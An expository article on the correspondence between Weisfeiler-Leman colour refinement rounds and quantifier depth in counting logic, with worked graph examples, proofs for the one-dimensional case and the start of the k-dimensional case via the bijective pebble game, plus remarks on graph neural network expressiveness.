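# Weisfeiler-Leman refinement rounds and quantifier depth in counting logic: the correspondence and what it says about graph neural networks

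## Graphs, colour refinement and counting logic: what the terms mean

The Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm is a method for telling graphs apart. It colours the vertices of a graph, then recolours them in rounds according to the colours of nearby vertices, until another round would not separate any more of them. Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman introduced it in 1968, in a version that colours ordered pairs of vertices. According to Weisstein's *Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm*, they wanted to bring a graph into canonical form, a standard description that is the same however the vertices are numbered. Logicians later found that the algorithm detects exactly the differences between graphs that a certain restricted kind of formula can express. In 2019 machine-learning researchers found that it also sets the limit on which graphs the standard neural networks for graph-shaped data can tell apart.

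### Graphs, and what it is to distinguish them

A graph consists of a finite set of vertices and a set of edges, each joining two different vertices. Edges have no direction, and at most one edge joins any pair of vertices. The neighbours of a vertex are the vertices that share an edge with it, and its degree is the number of its neighbours. Vertices may also carry labels, such as the chemical element of each atom in a molecule, but the vertices in the examples below have no labels.

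An isomorphism between two graphs is a one-to-one matching of their vertices in which two vertices of the first graph share an edge exactly when their partners in the second do. Isomorphic graphs are the same graph with the vertices renamed. Checking a proposed matching is easy, but finding an isomorphism is hard because two graphs with 20 vertices each allow more than 10¹⁸ matchings. In *An Introduction to the Weisfeiler–Leman Algorithm and Recent Developments*, Schweitzer (2025) counted the general problem of deciding isomorphism among the most important open problems in theoretical computer science.

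A faster approach is to compute a property that isomorphic graphs must share, such as the number of edges, and compare the results. If the results differ, the graphs are not isomorphic, and the procedure *distinguishes* them. Graphs with the same result may still be non-isomorphic. A procedure *identifies* a graph if it distinguishes that graph from every graph not isomorphic to it.

Many of these comparisons use multisets, which are collections where repetition matters but order does not. For example, {{1, 2, 2}} and {{2, 1, 2}} are the same multiset, but {{1, 2}} is a different one. The degrees of all the vertices in a graph form a multiset, and so do the colours of a vertex's neighbours.

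### Colour refinement on a path with five vertices

The simplest form of the algorithm is colour refinement. All vertices of an unlabelled graph start with the same colour. In each round, every vertex v receives a new colour made of two parts, its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' old colours. With cᵗ(v) for the colour of v after t rounds and N(v) for the set of its neighbours, the rule is

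cᵗ⁺¹(v) = ( cᵗ(v), {{ cᵗ(w) : w ∈ N(v) }} ).

Two vertices therefore still share a colour after a round only if they shared one before it and have the same number of neighbours of each colour. Written out in full, the colours would soon become long nested lists. In *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification*, Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992) describe the usual remedy, which is to sort the new colours after each round, replace them with short numbers, and keep a table of what each number stands for. The table is needed to compare the colours of two different graphs.

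The example graph has five vertices in a row, v1 to v5, with an edge between each one and the next. Letters stand for colours, and each round uses new letters.

| Round | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | Colour classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a | a | a | a | 1 |
| 1 | b | c | c | c | b | 2 |
| 2 | d | e | f | e | d | 3 |
| 3 | g | h | i | h | g | 3 |

Round 1 separates the vertices by degree, because the two ends have one neighbour each and the three inner vertices have two. Round 2 separates v3 from v2 and v4, because both neighbours of v3 are inner vertices, while v2 and v4 each have one inner neighbour and one end. Round 3 changes only the letters, since vertices that shared a colour after round 2 still share one. The colouring after round 2 is therefore the *stable colouring*, and colour refinement on this path takes two rounds. No procedure that respects isomorphism could refine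 it further, because reversing the path is an isomorphism from the path to itself that swaps v1 with v5 and v2 with v4.

On a graph with n vertices, the process settles in fewer than n rounds, because every round before the stable colouring adds at least one colour class and there can be at most n classes. Conventions differ on where to start counting rounds. Lichter, Raßmann and Schweitzer (2024), in *Computational complexity of the Weisfeiler-Leman dimension*, describe colour refinement as starting from the degrees, so on the path it would start from the second row of the table and finish one round sooner. The difference matters only when rounds are matched with another quantity, where it causes off-by-one errors.

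To compare two graphs, one runs colour refinement on both. It distinguishes them once they differ in their *colour histograms*, the number of vertices of each colour. The path and the graph made of a triangle and a separate edge both have five vertices and four edges. Their histograms agree after round 1, since each graph has two vertices of degree 1 and three of degree 2. They differ after round 2, because the neighbour of a degree-1 vertex has degree 2 in the path and degree 1 in the other graph.

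Colour refinement cannot always distinguish two different graphs. Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, gives the standard example of a six-vertex cycle and a graph made of two separate triangles. Every vertex in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so all twelve vertices start with the same colour and still share one colour after every round.

### Formulas about graphs

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about the vertices of a graph. Its smallest formulas are x = y and E(x,y), which means that an edge joins x and y. Larger formulas combine these using ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), → ("if … then"), and the quantifiers ∃x ("there is a vertex x such that") and ∀x ("for every vertex x").

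In the formula ∃y E(x,y) the variable y is *bound*, because a quantifier governs it, and x is *free*. The formula expresses a property of a single vertex, that x has a neighbour, and it has no truth value until someone says which vertex x is. A formula without free variables, such as ∀x ∃y E(x,y), is a *sentence*, and it is true or false of a whole graph. A logic distinguishes two graphs if one of its sentences is true of one and false of the other. The sentence

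∃x ∃y ∃z ( E(x,y) ∧ E(y,z) ∧ E(z,x) )

states that the graph contains a triangle, so it distinguishes the two triangles from the six-cycle, where colour refinement could not.

That sentence uses three variables because it has to refer to three vertices at once. Other statements about several vertices can manage with fewer, since a formula may use the same variable name again. Before an example, the language needs one more device, the *counting quantifier* ∃≥i x, "there are at least i vertices x such that". The ordinary ∃x is ∃≥1 x, and "exactly i", here ∃=i x, abbreviates "at least i and not at least i + 1". The statement "every vertex has a neighbour of degree 5" then becomes

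∀x ∃y ( E(x,y) ∧ ∃=5 x E(y,x) ).

The outer quantifier introduces an arbitrary vertex x, and the next introduces a neighbour y. The inner quantifier then counts the neighbours of y, reusing the name x for them. This is safe because the formula refers to the first vertex only in E(x,y), and the inner quantifier governs only the x inside its own scope. The first vertex is itself one of the five neighbours counted. Cai and colleagues liken reusing x to a computer program storing a new value in an old variable. Without reuse, the formula would need a third variable, z, but its meaning would be the same.

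C^k is first-order logic with counting quantifiers and only k variable names, each of which can be reused. In *Describing Graphs*, Immerman and Lander (1990) studied these languages alongside the weaker L^k, which has k variables and only the ordinary quantifiers. The formula above belongs to C².

The other measure of a formula is its *quantifier depth*, the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. The example has depth 3 because ∀x contains ∃y, which contains the counting quantifier. Only nesting adds depth, so spelling out "exactly 5" as "at least 5 and not at least 6" leaves the depth at 3. The size of the number doesn't matter either, so "at least 500 neighbours" adds one level, just as "at least one" does.

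On the five-vertex path, two short C² formulas pick out the colour classes. The formula ∃=1 y E(x,y), of depth 1, is true of the two ends. To separate v2 and v4 from v3 one can write "x is not an end, but has a neighbour that is":

¬∃=1 y E(x,y) ∧ ∃y ( E(x,y) ∧ ∃=1 x E(y,x) ).

This formula has depth 2. No depth-1 formula with two variables would work, since v2 and v3 both have two neighbours and two non-neighbours. Colour refinement separates the ends in round 1 and the middle vertex in round 2, matching the depths of the formulas. In *Some remarks on the uncolored versions of the original CFI-graphs*, Chen, Flum and Liu (2025) use similar two-variable formulas, based on the distance from an endpoint, to distinguish every path from every other path.

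### What counting adds

With an unlimited supply of variables, counting quantifiers add nothing but convenience. "At least three vertices have property φ" is an ordinary first-order statement:

∃x ∃y ∃z ( x ≠ y ∧ x ≠ z ∧ y ≠ z ∧ φ(x) ∧ φ(y) ∧ φ(z) ).

The same trick works for any number, but larger numbers require more variables and greater quantifier depth. Grohe's example is the statement that every vertex has degree at least d. With counting, it is ∀x ∃≥d y E(x,y), which has two variables and depth 2 for every d. Without counting, any equivalent formula needs at least d + 1 variables and depth at least d + 1.

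Counting adds expressive power once the number of variables is limited. With counting, one variable is enough to say that a graph has exactly five vertices: at least five x satisfy x = x, and it is not the case that at least six do. Chen and colleagues point out that no sentence of L⁵, which has five variables and no counting, expresses this. An argument of Immerman and Lander shows why. Suppose one graph has five vertices, another has six, and neither has any edges. Whenever a formula reassigns one of its five variables, the other four name at most four vertices, so each graph has at least one unnamed vertex. Without edges, all unnamed vertices are alike. The five variables can therefore form the same patterns of equal and unequal vertices in both graphs, however deeply the quantifiers are nested, so no sentence of L⁵ distinguishes the two graphs.

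Counting quantifiers cannot always replace additional variables. The six-cycle and the two triangles satisfy the same sentences of C². Immerman and Lander proved that this remains true when the vertices are given three colours, so that each triangle has one vertex of each colour and the colours repeat in order round the cycle. A formula with two variables can count a vertex's neighbours by colour, but it cannot check whether two of those neighbours are adjacent, because that requires referring to three vertices at once.

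### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input and computes a vector, a list of real numbers, for each vertex. In the common *message-passing* design, each layer of the network updates the vector of every vertex from the vertex's own vector and the multiset of its neighbours' vectors. With hᵗ(v) for the vector of v after t layers, the core model that Grohe sets out is

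hᵗ⁺¹(v) = comb( hᵗ(v), agg {{ hᵗ(w) : w ∈ N(v) }} ).

The function agg turns the neighbours' vectors into a single vector, for instance by adding them, and comb merges the result with the vertex's own vector. Training adjusts the numerical weights in these functions. The functions may differ between layers but are the same for every vertex, so isomorphic graphs always receive matching vectors. If the task calls for one answer about the whole graph, a further step, the *readout*, aggregates the vectors of all vertices. The formula has the same shape as the rule for colour refinement, except that colour refinement keeps the pair of old colour and multiset intact, whereas agg and comb may send two different pairs to the same vector.

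### The correspondence

The k-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, or k-WL, colours k-tuples of vertices instead of single vertices, and 1-WL is colour refinement. k-WL distinguishes two graphs exactly when some sentence of C^(k+1) is true of one and false of the other, and its rounds correspond to quantifier depth. Immerman and Lander proved this for colour refinement and C² in 1990. They also stated the general case and remarked that its proof is similar. Cai and colleagues published a full proof for every k in 1992.

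## One-dimensional refinement and two-variable counting logic, round by round

For k = 1, the correspondence links colour refinement with C², the counting logic formulas that use only two variable names. The proof is short because a round of refinement and a counting quantifier both count the vertices of a given kind around a given vertex. Vertices that refinement separates in r rounds differ on a formula of depth r, but graphs that it distinguishes in r rounds differ on a sentence of depth r + 1. Published statements of the theorem do not always distinguish the two depths.

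### Two trees with the same degrees

The example uses two trees with six vertices each. Both have a centre with three legs, where a leg is a path that starts at a neighbour of the centre and leads away from it. The legs have 1, 1 and 3 vertices in tree A, and 1, 2 and 2 in tree B.

All vertices share one colour in round 0, and round 1 sorts them by degree. Each tree has one vertex of degree 3, two of degree 2 and three of degree 1, so the histograms agree after round 1. A round-2 colour consists of a vertex's own degree and the multiset of its neighbours' degrees:

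| Own degree | Neighbours' degrees | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | {{1, 1, 2}} | 1 (centre) | 0 |
| 3 | {{1, 2, 2}} | 0 | 1 (centre) |
| 2 | {{2, 3}} | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | {{1, 2}} | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | {{1, 3}} | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | {{3}} | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | {{2}} | 1 | 2 |

The histograms now differ. The trees share only the two colours of degree-1 vertices, and these occur in different numbers. Round 3 splits nothing further, because the only vertices that still share a colour within a tree can be swapped by an automorphism. In tree A these are the two one-vertex legs, and in tree B they are corresponding vertices on the two longer legs.

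### A formula for every colour

The first half of the proof shows that for every colour c that can arise in round r, there is a C² formula φ_c(x) of depth r that is true, in every graph, of exactly the vertices with that colour. Krebs and Verbitsky (2014), in *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic*, state this as a lemma that follows by induction on the rounds. Schwarzentruber (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, writes out the formula.

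In round 0, all vertices of an unlabelled graph have the same colour, and the depth-0 formula x = x is true of every vertex. If the vertices have labels, the round-0 formula lists the labels of x instead.

Now suppose that every round-r colour has its formula. A colour c of round r + 1 consists of an old colour b and a multiset of round-r colours. Let d₁, …, d_m be the different colours in that multiset, and let n₁, …, n_m be the number of times each occurs. Then φ_c(x) is the conjunction of three parts:

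φ_b(x)

∃=n₁ y ( E(x,y) ∧ φ_d₁(y) ) ∧ … ∧ ∃=n_m y ( E(x,y) ∧ φ_d_m(y) )

∀y ( E(x,y) → ( φ_d₁(y) ∨ … ∨ φ_d_m(y) ) )

The first part gives the old colour of x. The second requires x to have exactly as many neighbours of each listed colour as the multiset specifies, and the third rules out neighbours of any other colour. If the multiset is empty, the second part is omitted and the third requires only that x have no neighbours.

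The formula needs only two variable names, because φ_d(y) is φ_d(x) with x and y swapped throughout, and its inner quantifiers can reuse x, as in the earlier formula about neighbours of degree 5. The formula has depth r + 1, because each new quantifier encloses formulas of depth r.

For the centre of tree A the recipe gives, once the redundant parts are gone,

∃=3 y E(x,y) ∧ ∃=2 y ( E(x,y) ∧ ∃=1 x E(y,x) ) ∧ ∃=1 y ( E(x,y) ∧ ∃=2 x E(y,x) ).

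In words, x has three neighbours, two of degree 1 and one of degree 2. The formula has depth 2, and no other vertex of either tree satisfies it.

### Graded modal logic, and the way back from formulas to colours

Every quantifier in these formulas ranges over the neighbours of the current vertex. The C² formulas with this restriction make up *graded modal logic*. Its formulas start from the vertex labels and the trivially true x = x, combine with ¬, ∧ and ∨, and gain depth in one way only, by passing from a formula ψ(y) to

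∃≥i y ( E(x,y) ∧ ψ(y) ).

The universal quantifier above fits the pattern, since "all neighbours satisfy ψ" means that it is not the case that at least one neighbour fails to. Logicians usually leave the variables out. They write ◇≥i ψ for "at least i neighbours satisfy ψ" and □ψ for "all neighbours satisfy ψ". In this notation Schwarzentruber describes a blue vertex with three red neighbours, five green ones and no others as

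blue ∧ ◇=3 red ∧ ◇=5 green ∧ □(red ∨ green).

The second half of the proof shows that if two vertices u and v, in the same graph or in different graphs, have the same round-r colour, then they satisfy the same graded modal formulas of depth at most r. Grohe calls this obvious to researchers in the field but proves it, again by induction on r.

When r = 0, the formulas have no quantifiers and can express only the labels, which the round-0 colours record. Now suppose the claim holds for r, and let u and v share a colour after round r + 1. A formula of depth at most r + 1 combines, using "not", "and" and "or", label statements and formulas ∃≥i y ( E(x,y) ∧ ψ(y) ) in which ψ has depth at most r, so it is enough to show that u and v agree on each of these components. By assumption, whether ψ holds at a vertex depends only on that vertex's round-r colour. We can therefore find how many neighbours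 of u satisfy ψ by adding up the number of neighbours it has of each colour that makes ψ true. Since u and v share a round-(r + 1) colour, they have equally many neighbours of every round-r colour, so the total is the same for v and reaches i for both vertices or for neither.

Together, the two halves imply that two vertices have the same colour after r rounds if and only if they satisfy the same graded modal formulas of depth at most r.

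Krebs and Verbitsky describe what such a colour contains by unfolding a connected graph from a vertex x into a tree. The tree's vertices are the walks from x that never turn straight back along the edge they have just used. Two vertices have the same round-r colour exactly when their trees, cut off at distance r from the root, are isomorphic with root matched to root. A graph that is a tree unfolds into itself. The centres of trees A and B each have three branches, but only one branch reaches distance 2 in A, while two do in B. Every cycle unfolds into the same infinite path, whatever its length.

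### Why non-neighbours add nothing once the histograms agree

C² also allows quantifiers over vertices that are not neighbours of x. For single vertices in different graphs this makes it stronger than colour refinement. Grohe's example is a pair of cycles of different lengths. A vertex of a triangle and a vertex of a six-cycle have the same colour in every round, yet the formula

∃y ( ¬(x = y) ∧ ¬E(x,y) ),

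The depth-1 formula "there is another vertex that is not a neighbour of x" is true in the six-cycle and false in the triangle.

The advantage disappears when the two graphs have equal histograms, because the size of a colour class and the number of a vertex's neighbours in it determine the number of non-neighbours. For example, if a graph has five green vertices and a non-green vertex v has two green neighbours, then three green vertices are not neighbours of v.

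For the proof, suppose G and H have equal histograms after round r. Their histograms are then equal after every earlier round, because each vertex's new colour includes its previous one. We claim that for every s up to r, vertices with the same round-s colour satisfy the same C² formulas of depth at most s with one free variable, even if one vertex is in G and the other in H.

The case s = 0 is as before. For the step from s to s + 1, let u and v share a round-(s + 1) colour and consider a formula ∃≥i y χ(x,y), where χ has depth at most s. Every quantified part of χ binds one of the two variables, so at most one is left free in it. χ is therefore a combination of the atoms x = y and E(x,y) with formulas about x alone and formulas about y alone. Once x stands for u, three facts about a vertex w and its relation to u settle whether w satisfies χ:

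- whether w is u itself, a neighbour of u, or neither
- the round-s colour of u
- the round-s colour of w

It remains to count the vertices w of each colour in each position. Since u and v share a round-(s + 1) colour, they have the same round-s colour and equally many neighbours of each round-s colour. The number of vertices of a given colour that are neither u nor a neighbour of u is the size of the colour class, minus the number of u's neighbours in it, minus one if u is in it. The corresponding number for v is the same, because the histograms agree and so the class sizes do too. So equally many vertices satisfy χ in both graphs, and the formula has the same truth value at u and v.

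The middle of this argument depends on the restriction to two variables. With a third variable, a part of χ could relate w to both u and another vertex, and the colours of single vertices would no longer determine whether that part is true.

When G and H are the same graph, the histograms agree trivially, so within one graph round-r colours match both C² formulas and graded modal formulas of depth r. Grohe uses the name 1-WL for a variant of colour refinement that counts both neighbours and non-neighbours in every round, though many authors do not distinguish the two. He shows by the same subtraction that the two procedures distinguish the same pairs of graphs in every round. They can give different results only when comparing a vertex of one graph with a vertex of another, as with the two cycles.

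### The extra quantifier in a sentence

A sentence has no free variable, so it needs one quantifier to introduce a vertex before it can express anything about it. A C² sentence of depth at most r + 1 is a Boolean combination of sentences ∃≥i x ψ(x) in which ψ has depth at most r. If G and H have equal histograms after round r, then ψ is true of the same round-r colours in both graphs, and hence of equally many vertices, so the C² sentence has the same truth value in G and H.

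Conversely, if the histograms differ after round r, then some colour c occurs i times in one graph and fewer times in the other. The sentence ∃≥i x φ_c(x), which has depth r + 1, distinguishes the graphs. This completes the proof for k = 1 that two graphs have equal histograms after round r exactly when they satisfy the same C² sentences of depth at most r + 1.

The outer quantifier corresponds to comparing the histograms, which happens after the rounds and does not count as one. Even with r = 0, this comparison shows whether the graphs have equally many vertices, and a sentence of depth 1 can also express that.

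For the two trees r is 2, so there must be a distinguishing sentence of depth 3. One is

∃x ( ∃=3 y E(x,y) ∧ ∃≥2 y ( E(x,y) ∧ ∃=1 x E(y,x) ) ),

The sentence "some vertex of degree 3 has at least two neighbours of degree 1" is true of tree A but false of tree B, where the only vertex of degree 3 has a single neighbour of degree 1. It has depth 3, with nested quantifiers ∃x, ∃≥2 y and ∃=1 x. By the theorem, no C² sentence of depth 2 distinguishes the trees, however large its counting thresholds, because their histograms still agree after round 1.

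The literature is not consistent about the added one. Verbitsky's talk slides, *The Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension and the Speed of Color Stabilization* (2018), give a careful version for all k. If a sentence of depth r + 1 with k + 1 variables distinguishes two graphs, then k-WL distinguishes them after r rounds. Conversely, if k-WL distinguishes them after r rounds, then some sentence of depth r + k with k + 1 variables does too. For k = 1, both depths are r + 1. Kiefer and de Mel (2025), in *A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement*, write instead that the number of rounds until two graphs receive different colourings "equals" the minimum depth of a distinguishing C² sentence. By their own definition of a round, the minimum depth is one greater, as the two trees show. Grohe and Verbitsky, in *Testing Graph Isomorphism in Parallel by Playing a Game*, also match r rounds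 with depth r, for k of at least 2. The slip is harmless in both papers, since Kiefer and de Mel's is about rounds and Grohe and Verbitsky's needs depth only up to a constant factor. It does matter in small examples, and when rounds correspond to something countable, such as the layers of a neural network. Authors who start by colouring vertices by degree, as Lichter and colleagues do, shift the count again, so their round r corresponds to sentences of depth r + 2.

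### One round after the colouring settles

On a single graph, refinement can stop as soon as a round splits no colour class, but when comparing two graphs this may be one round too early. For example, the six-cycle and a graph made of three separate edges both have six vertices, but every vertex has degree 2 in the first and degree 1 in the second. Both colourings are stable from round 0 because all vertices within each graph have the same degree. The histograms agree in round 0 because all twelve vertices have the same colour. Round 1 distinguishes the graphs without splitting a class in either, because the new colours record two neighbours in one graph and one neighbour in the other. The sentence ∀x ∃=2 y E(x,y), of depth 2, expresses this difference.

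Which colouring an implementation returns therefore matters. Kiefer and de Mel define the output as the colouring just before the first round that splits no class. On both of these graphs that is the initial uniform colouring, so comparing the outputs would miss the difference. Schwarzentruber takes the colouring one round later, which contains the degrees. *Logical complexity of graphs* (2010) colours both graphs together and stops only when no class of the combined colouring splits.

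The problem remains even when refinement starts from the degrees. The coloring of the graph made of a triangle and a separate edge is stable after round 1, but refinement does not distinguish this graph from the five-vertex path until round 2.

If colour refinement ever distinguishes G from H, it does so at most one round after the colouring of G becomes stable. Suppose the colouring of G is stable after round s, and the histograms of G and H agree after round s + 1. Then all vertices of G with the same round-s colour receive the same colour in round s + 1. Every round-(s + 1) colour in H also occurs in G, so the vertices of H follow the same rule. Round s + 1 therefore splits no class even when the vertices of both graphs are pooled, so no later round can split one either, and the histograms continue to agree.

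Therefore, if colour refinement distinguishes G from H, it does so by round s + 1, and a C² sentence of depth s + 2 distinguishes them. Krebs and Verbitsky prove the same bound. One of the two added levels accounts for the extra round and the other for the outer quantifier. The six-cycle and the three edges need both levels, with s = 0 and depth 2, and the triangle with its separate edge and the path also need both, with s = 1 and depth 3. The two six-vertex trees do not need both, because they are stable after round 2 and depth 3 is enough to distinguish them.

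Krebs and Verbitsky also show that if the graphs have equally many vertices and at least one of them is connected, the last comparison only needs to check which colours occur after round s + 1, not how often. This is because a stable colouring fixes the ratio between the sizes of any two colour classes joined by edges. For example, if every red vertex has two blue neighbours and every blue vertex has three red ones, counting the red-blue edges from both sides shows that twice the number of red vertices equals three times the number of blue ones. In a connected graph such ratios link all the classes, so the total number of vertices determines the size of each. In a disconnected graph, the total may not determine the class sizes. A graph made of one triangle and four separate edges has eleven vertices and the same two colours as a graph made of three triangles and one separate edge, but the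 first has three vertices of degree 2 and the second has nine.

### Where C² goes further than graded modal logic

Once the histograms agree, non-neighbours add no information, so any two graphs that C² distinguishes differ on a sentence ∃≥i x φ(x) in which φ is a graded modal formula. Only the outermost quantifier has to range beyond the neighbours, and the quantifier depth does not increase. C² therefore distinguishes the same pairs of graphs as graded modal logic with a count over all vertices added, but a single C² sentence that has to be correct on graphs of every size may have no equivalent in that logic.

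*The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) defines the intermediate logic, which extends graded modal logic with operators that count over all vertices and may occur at any level of nesting. It also defines the *counting rank* of a formula as the largest number in any of its counting operators or quantifiers. A small example separates the intermediate logic from C². A graph is complete if an edge joins every pair of its vertices, which C² expresses at depth 2:

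∀x ∀y ( x = y ∨ E(x,y) ).

No sentence of the intermediate logic is equivalent to this one. An equivalent sentence would have some counting rank c, and it would have to distinguish a complete graph with at least c + 2 vertices from a copy with one edge removed. Every vertex in either graph has at least c neighbours. It follows by induction, starting from the innermost parts of the sentence, that each part is true everywhere in both graphs or nowhere in either. If a part ψ is true of every vertex, then every vertex has at least c neighbours satisfying ψ, which is enough for any number in the sentence. If ψ is true of no vertex, then no vertex has such a neighbour. Counts over all vertices behave the same way. The sentence therefore cannot distinguish the two graphs.

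For any fixed n, the two graphs are still easy to tell apart. The sentence ∃x ∃=n−2 y E(x,y), "some vertex has exactly n − 2 neighbours", is true only of the graph with the missing edge. But the count n − 2 grows with n, so each size needs a new sentence.

The example also shows that the subtraction argument relies on exact counts. If we know only that a colour class has more than c vertices and that more than c of them are neighbours of v, the number of non-neighbours could be zero or a thousand. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025) develops a version of refinement that treats all multiplicities above c as the same. The first ℓ rounds of this refinement characterise the C² formulas of depth at most ℓ and counting rank at most c.

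## The general theorem: k-tuples, k+1 variables and the pebble game

Colour refinement cannot distinguish the six-cycle from the two triangles because it never records whether two neighbours of a vertex are adjacent to each other. The k-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, k-WL, records such facts by colouring *k-tuples*, which are ordered lists of k vertices, possibly with repeats. Its counterpart in logic is C^(k+1), and the correspondence again holds round by round. With several variables, the proof is easiest to follow through a two-player game, which also gives a practical way to show that k-WL cannot distinguish a particular pair of graphs.

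### Colouring k-tuples

Let k be at least 2. The initial colour of a tuple a = (a₁, …, a_k) is its *atomic type*, which records which entries are equal, which are adjacent, and what labels they carry. A tuple a of G and a tuple b of H have the same atomic type exactly when matching each aᵢ with bᵢ gives an isomorphism between the subgraphs induced by the two tuples. In an unlabelled graph, a pair has one of three atomic types: a vertex paired with itself, two adjacent vertices, or two distinct non-adjacent vertices.

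In each round, the algorithm tries every vertex w of the graph in every position of the tuple. Let a[i→w] be the tuple a with w in place of aᵢ. A single vertex w then produces k tuples, a[1→w] to a[k→w], and their old colours form a list of length k. The new colour of a consists of its old colour and the multiset of these lists, one for each vertex w:

cʳ⁺¹(a) = ( cʳ(a), {{ ( cʳ(a[1→w]), …, cʳ(a[k→w]) ) : w ∈ V }} ).

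The algorithm stops when a round splits no colour class. A graph with n vertices has nᵏ tuples and every earlier round adds at least one class, so this happens after at most nᵏ − 1 rounds. Cai and colleagues state that a computer can find the stable colouring in O(k²nᵏ⁺¹ log n) steps, which is polynomial in n for fixed k. The colour histogram now counts tuples instead of vertices, and k-WL distinguishes two graphs after r rounds if their round-r histograms differ. Grohe, Lichter and Neuen (2023) point out in *The Iteration Number of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* that, as with colour refinement, the comparison may need one round more than the stable colouring of either graph, but never more than one.

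When k = 2, the list for a pair (u,v) and a vertex w contains the colours of (w,v) and (u,w), so the new colour records how each vertex w relates to both u and v. Lichter, Ponomarenko and Schweitzer (2019), in *Walk refinement, walk logic, and the iteration number of the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm*, describe this as classifying pairs by the walks of length 2 from u to v. They leave the old colour out of the formula because the multiset already contains it. The walk that stays at u for its first step contributes the colours of (u,u) and (u,v), and its first colour identifies it because a pair of the form (u,u) never has the same colour as a pair of different vertices.

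For the six-cycle and the two triangles, 2-WL starts with equal histograms. Each graph has 36 ordered pairs, of which 6 pair a vertex with itself, 12 are adjacent and 18 are not. Every vertex has two neighbours, so a pair's round-1 colour depends only on its old colour and the number of neighbours that its two vertices have in common:

| Pair | Common neighbours | Two triangles | Six-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
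| A vertex with itself | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Adjacent | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Adjacent | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Not adjacent | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Not adjacent | 0 | 18 | 6 |

The histograms differ, so 2-WL distinguishes the graphs after one round. Round 1 splits none of the three colour classes of the two triangles, so their colouring is stable from round 0 and this comparison needs the extra round.

For each vertex w, the rule keeps the k colours that come from w together in one list. A weaker variant, *oblivious k-WL*, keeps a separate multiset for each position. For a pair (u,v), it records the colours of all pairs (w,v) and the colours of all pairs (u,w), but not which of them involve the same w. For every pair in both example graphs, each multiset contains the colour of one vertex paired with itself, two adjacent pairs and three non-adjacent pairs. Oblivious 2-WL therefore splits no colour class and cannot distinguish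 the graphs.

More generally, colour refinement cannot distinguish two *d-regular* graphs, in which every vertex has degree d, if they have the same number of vertices. Döring and Neuen (2026) state in *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in O(n) Rounds* that 2-WL is a complete isomorphism test for almost all regular graphs. However, 2-WL never separates pairs with the same atomic type in a *strongly regular* graph, which is a regular graph where the number of common neighbours of two different vertices depends only on whether they are adjacent.

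### Why one more vertex needs one more variable

A formula about a k-tuple uses the variables x₁ to x_k for its entries. To describe what a round records, it also needs a variable x_(k+1) for the new vertex w. Greater depth requires no more variables, because each tuple a[i→w] replaces aᵢ with w, so a subformula about that tuple can reuse xᵢ.

Distances give an example with three variables. Immerman and Lander build formulas for paths of bounded length by joining two shorter paths at a middle vertex. Let D₁(x,y) be the formula x = y ∨ E(x,y), which is true when the distance between x and y is at most 1. The formulas for distances of at most 2 and at most 4 are

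D₂(x,y) = ∃z ( D₁(x,z) ∧ D₁(z,y) )

D₄(x,y) = ∃z ( D₂(x,z) ∧ D₂(z,y) ).

D₂(x,z) is the formula ∃y ( D₁(x,y) ∧ D₁(y,z) ). It can reuse y for the middle vertex because it does not depend on the endpoint that y names outside the formula. Each further quantifier level doubles the distance, and three variables are always enough.

The same kind of reuse gives a formula for every colour. For each colour c that can arise in round r of k-WL, there is a C^(k+1) formula φ_c(x₁, …, x_k) of depth r that is true, in every graph, of exactly the tuples with that colour. In round 0 the formula spells out the atomic type. A colour c of round r + 1 consists of an old colour b and a multiset of lists. Its formula is the conjunction of φ_b, the statement

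∃=m x_(k+1) ( φ_t₁(x_(k+1), x₂, …, x_k) ∧ … ∧ φ_t_k(x₁, …, x_(k−1), x_(k+1)) )

for each list (t₁, …, t_k) that occurs m times, and the statement that the graph has exactly as many vertices as the multiset has lists. This last part leaves no room for a vertex with an unlisted combination of colours. To put x_(k+1) in the i-th place of a formula, one swaps the names xᵢ and x_(k+1) throughout. The inner quantifiers that used x_(k+1) then use xᵢ, so k + 1 names are still enough, and the depth rises by one to r + 1.

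Cai and colleagues prove that such formulas exist without writing them out. On graphs of a fixed size, only finitely many C^(k+1) formulas of a given depth differ in meaning, so a finite conjunction can express everything true of a tuple that formulas up to that depth can express.

For k = 1, the formula has to state separately that the new vertex is a neighbour of x. This is unnecessary when k is at least 2, because each entry of a appears with w in at least one of the tuples a[i→w], and that tuple's colour records whether the two are adjacent. Cai and colleagues also observe that if each round keeps only the set of lists that occur and ignores how often each one occurs, the algorithm corresponds to L^(k+1), the logic with k + 1 variables and only the ordinary quantifiers.

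### The bijective pebble game

The formulas φ_c show that the logic can express every difference that k-WL detects. The converse requires an argument about all formulas of a given depth, which the *bijective pebble game* makes manageable. Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, play on two graphs G and H with k + 1 numbered pairs of pebbles. One pebble of each pair goes on a vertex of G and the other on a vertex of H. Spoiler tries to expose a difference between the graphs, and Duplicator tries to keep the pebbled vertices looking alike. The pairs correspond to the variables of C^(k+1), and the pebbled vertices are the current values of those variables. A move has three steps:

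1. Spoiler picks up a pebble pair, either from the graphs or from the unused pairs beside them.
2. Duplicator chooses a bijection f from the vertices of G to those of H, which is a one-to-one matching of all the vertices.
3. Spoiler chooses a vertex v of G, and places one pebble of the pair on v and the other on f(v).

Spoiler wins as soon as the map from each pebbled vertex in G to its partner in H is not an isomorphism between the two pebbled subgraphs. This happens, for example, if two pebbles lie on adjacent vertices in G while their partners lie on non-adjacent vertices in H, or if two pebbles share a vertex in only one of the graphs. Duplicator survives r moves if Spoiler has not won by the end of move r.

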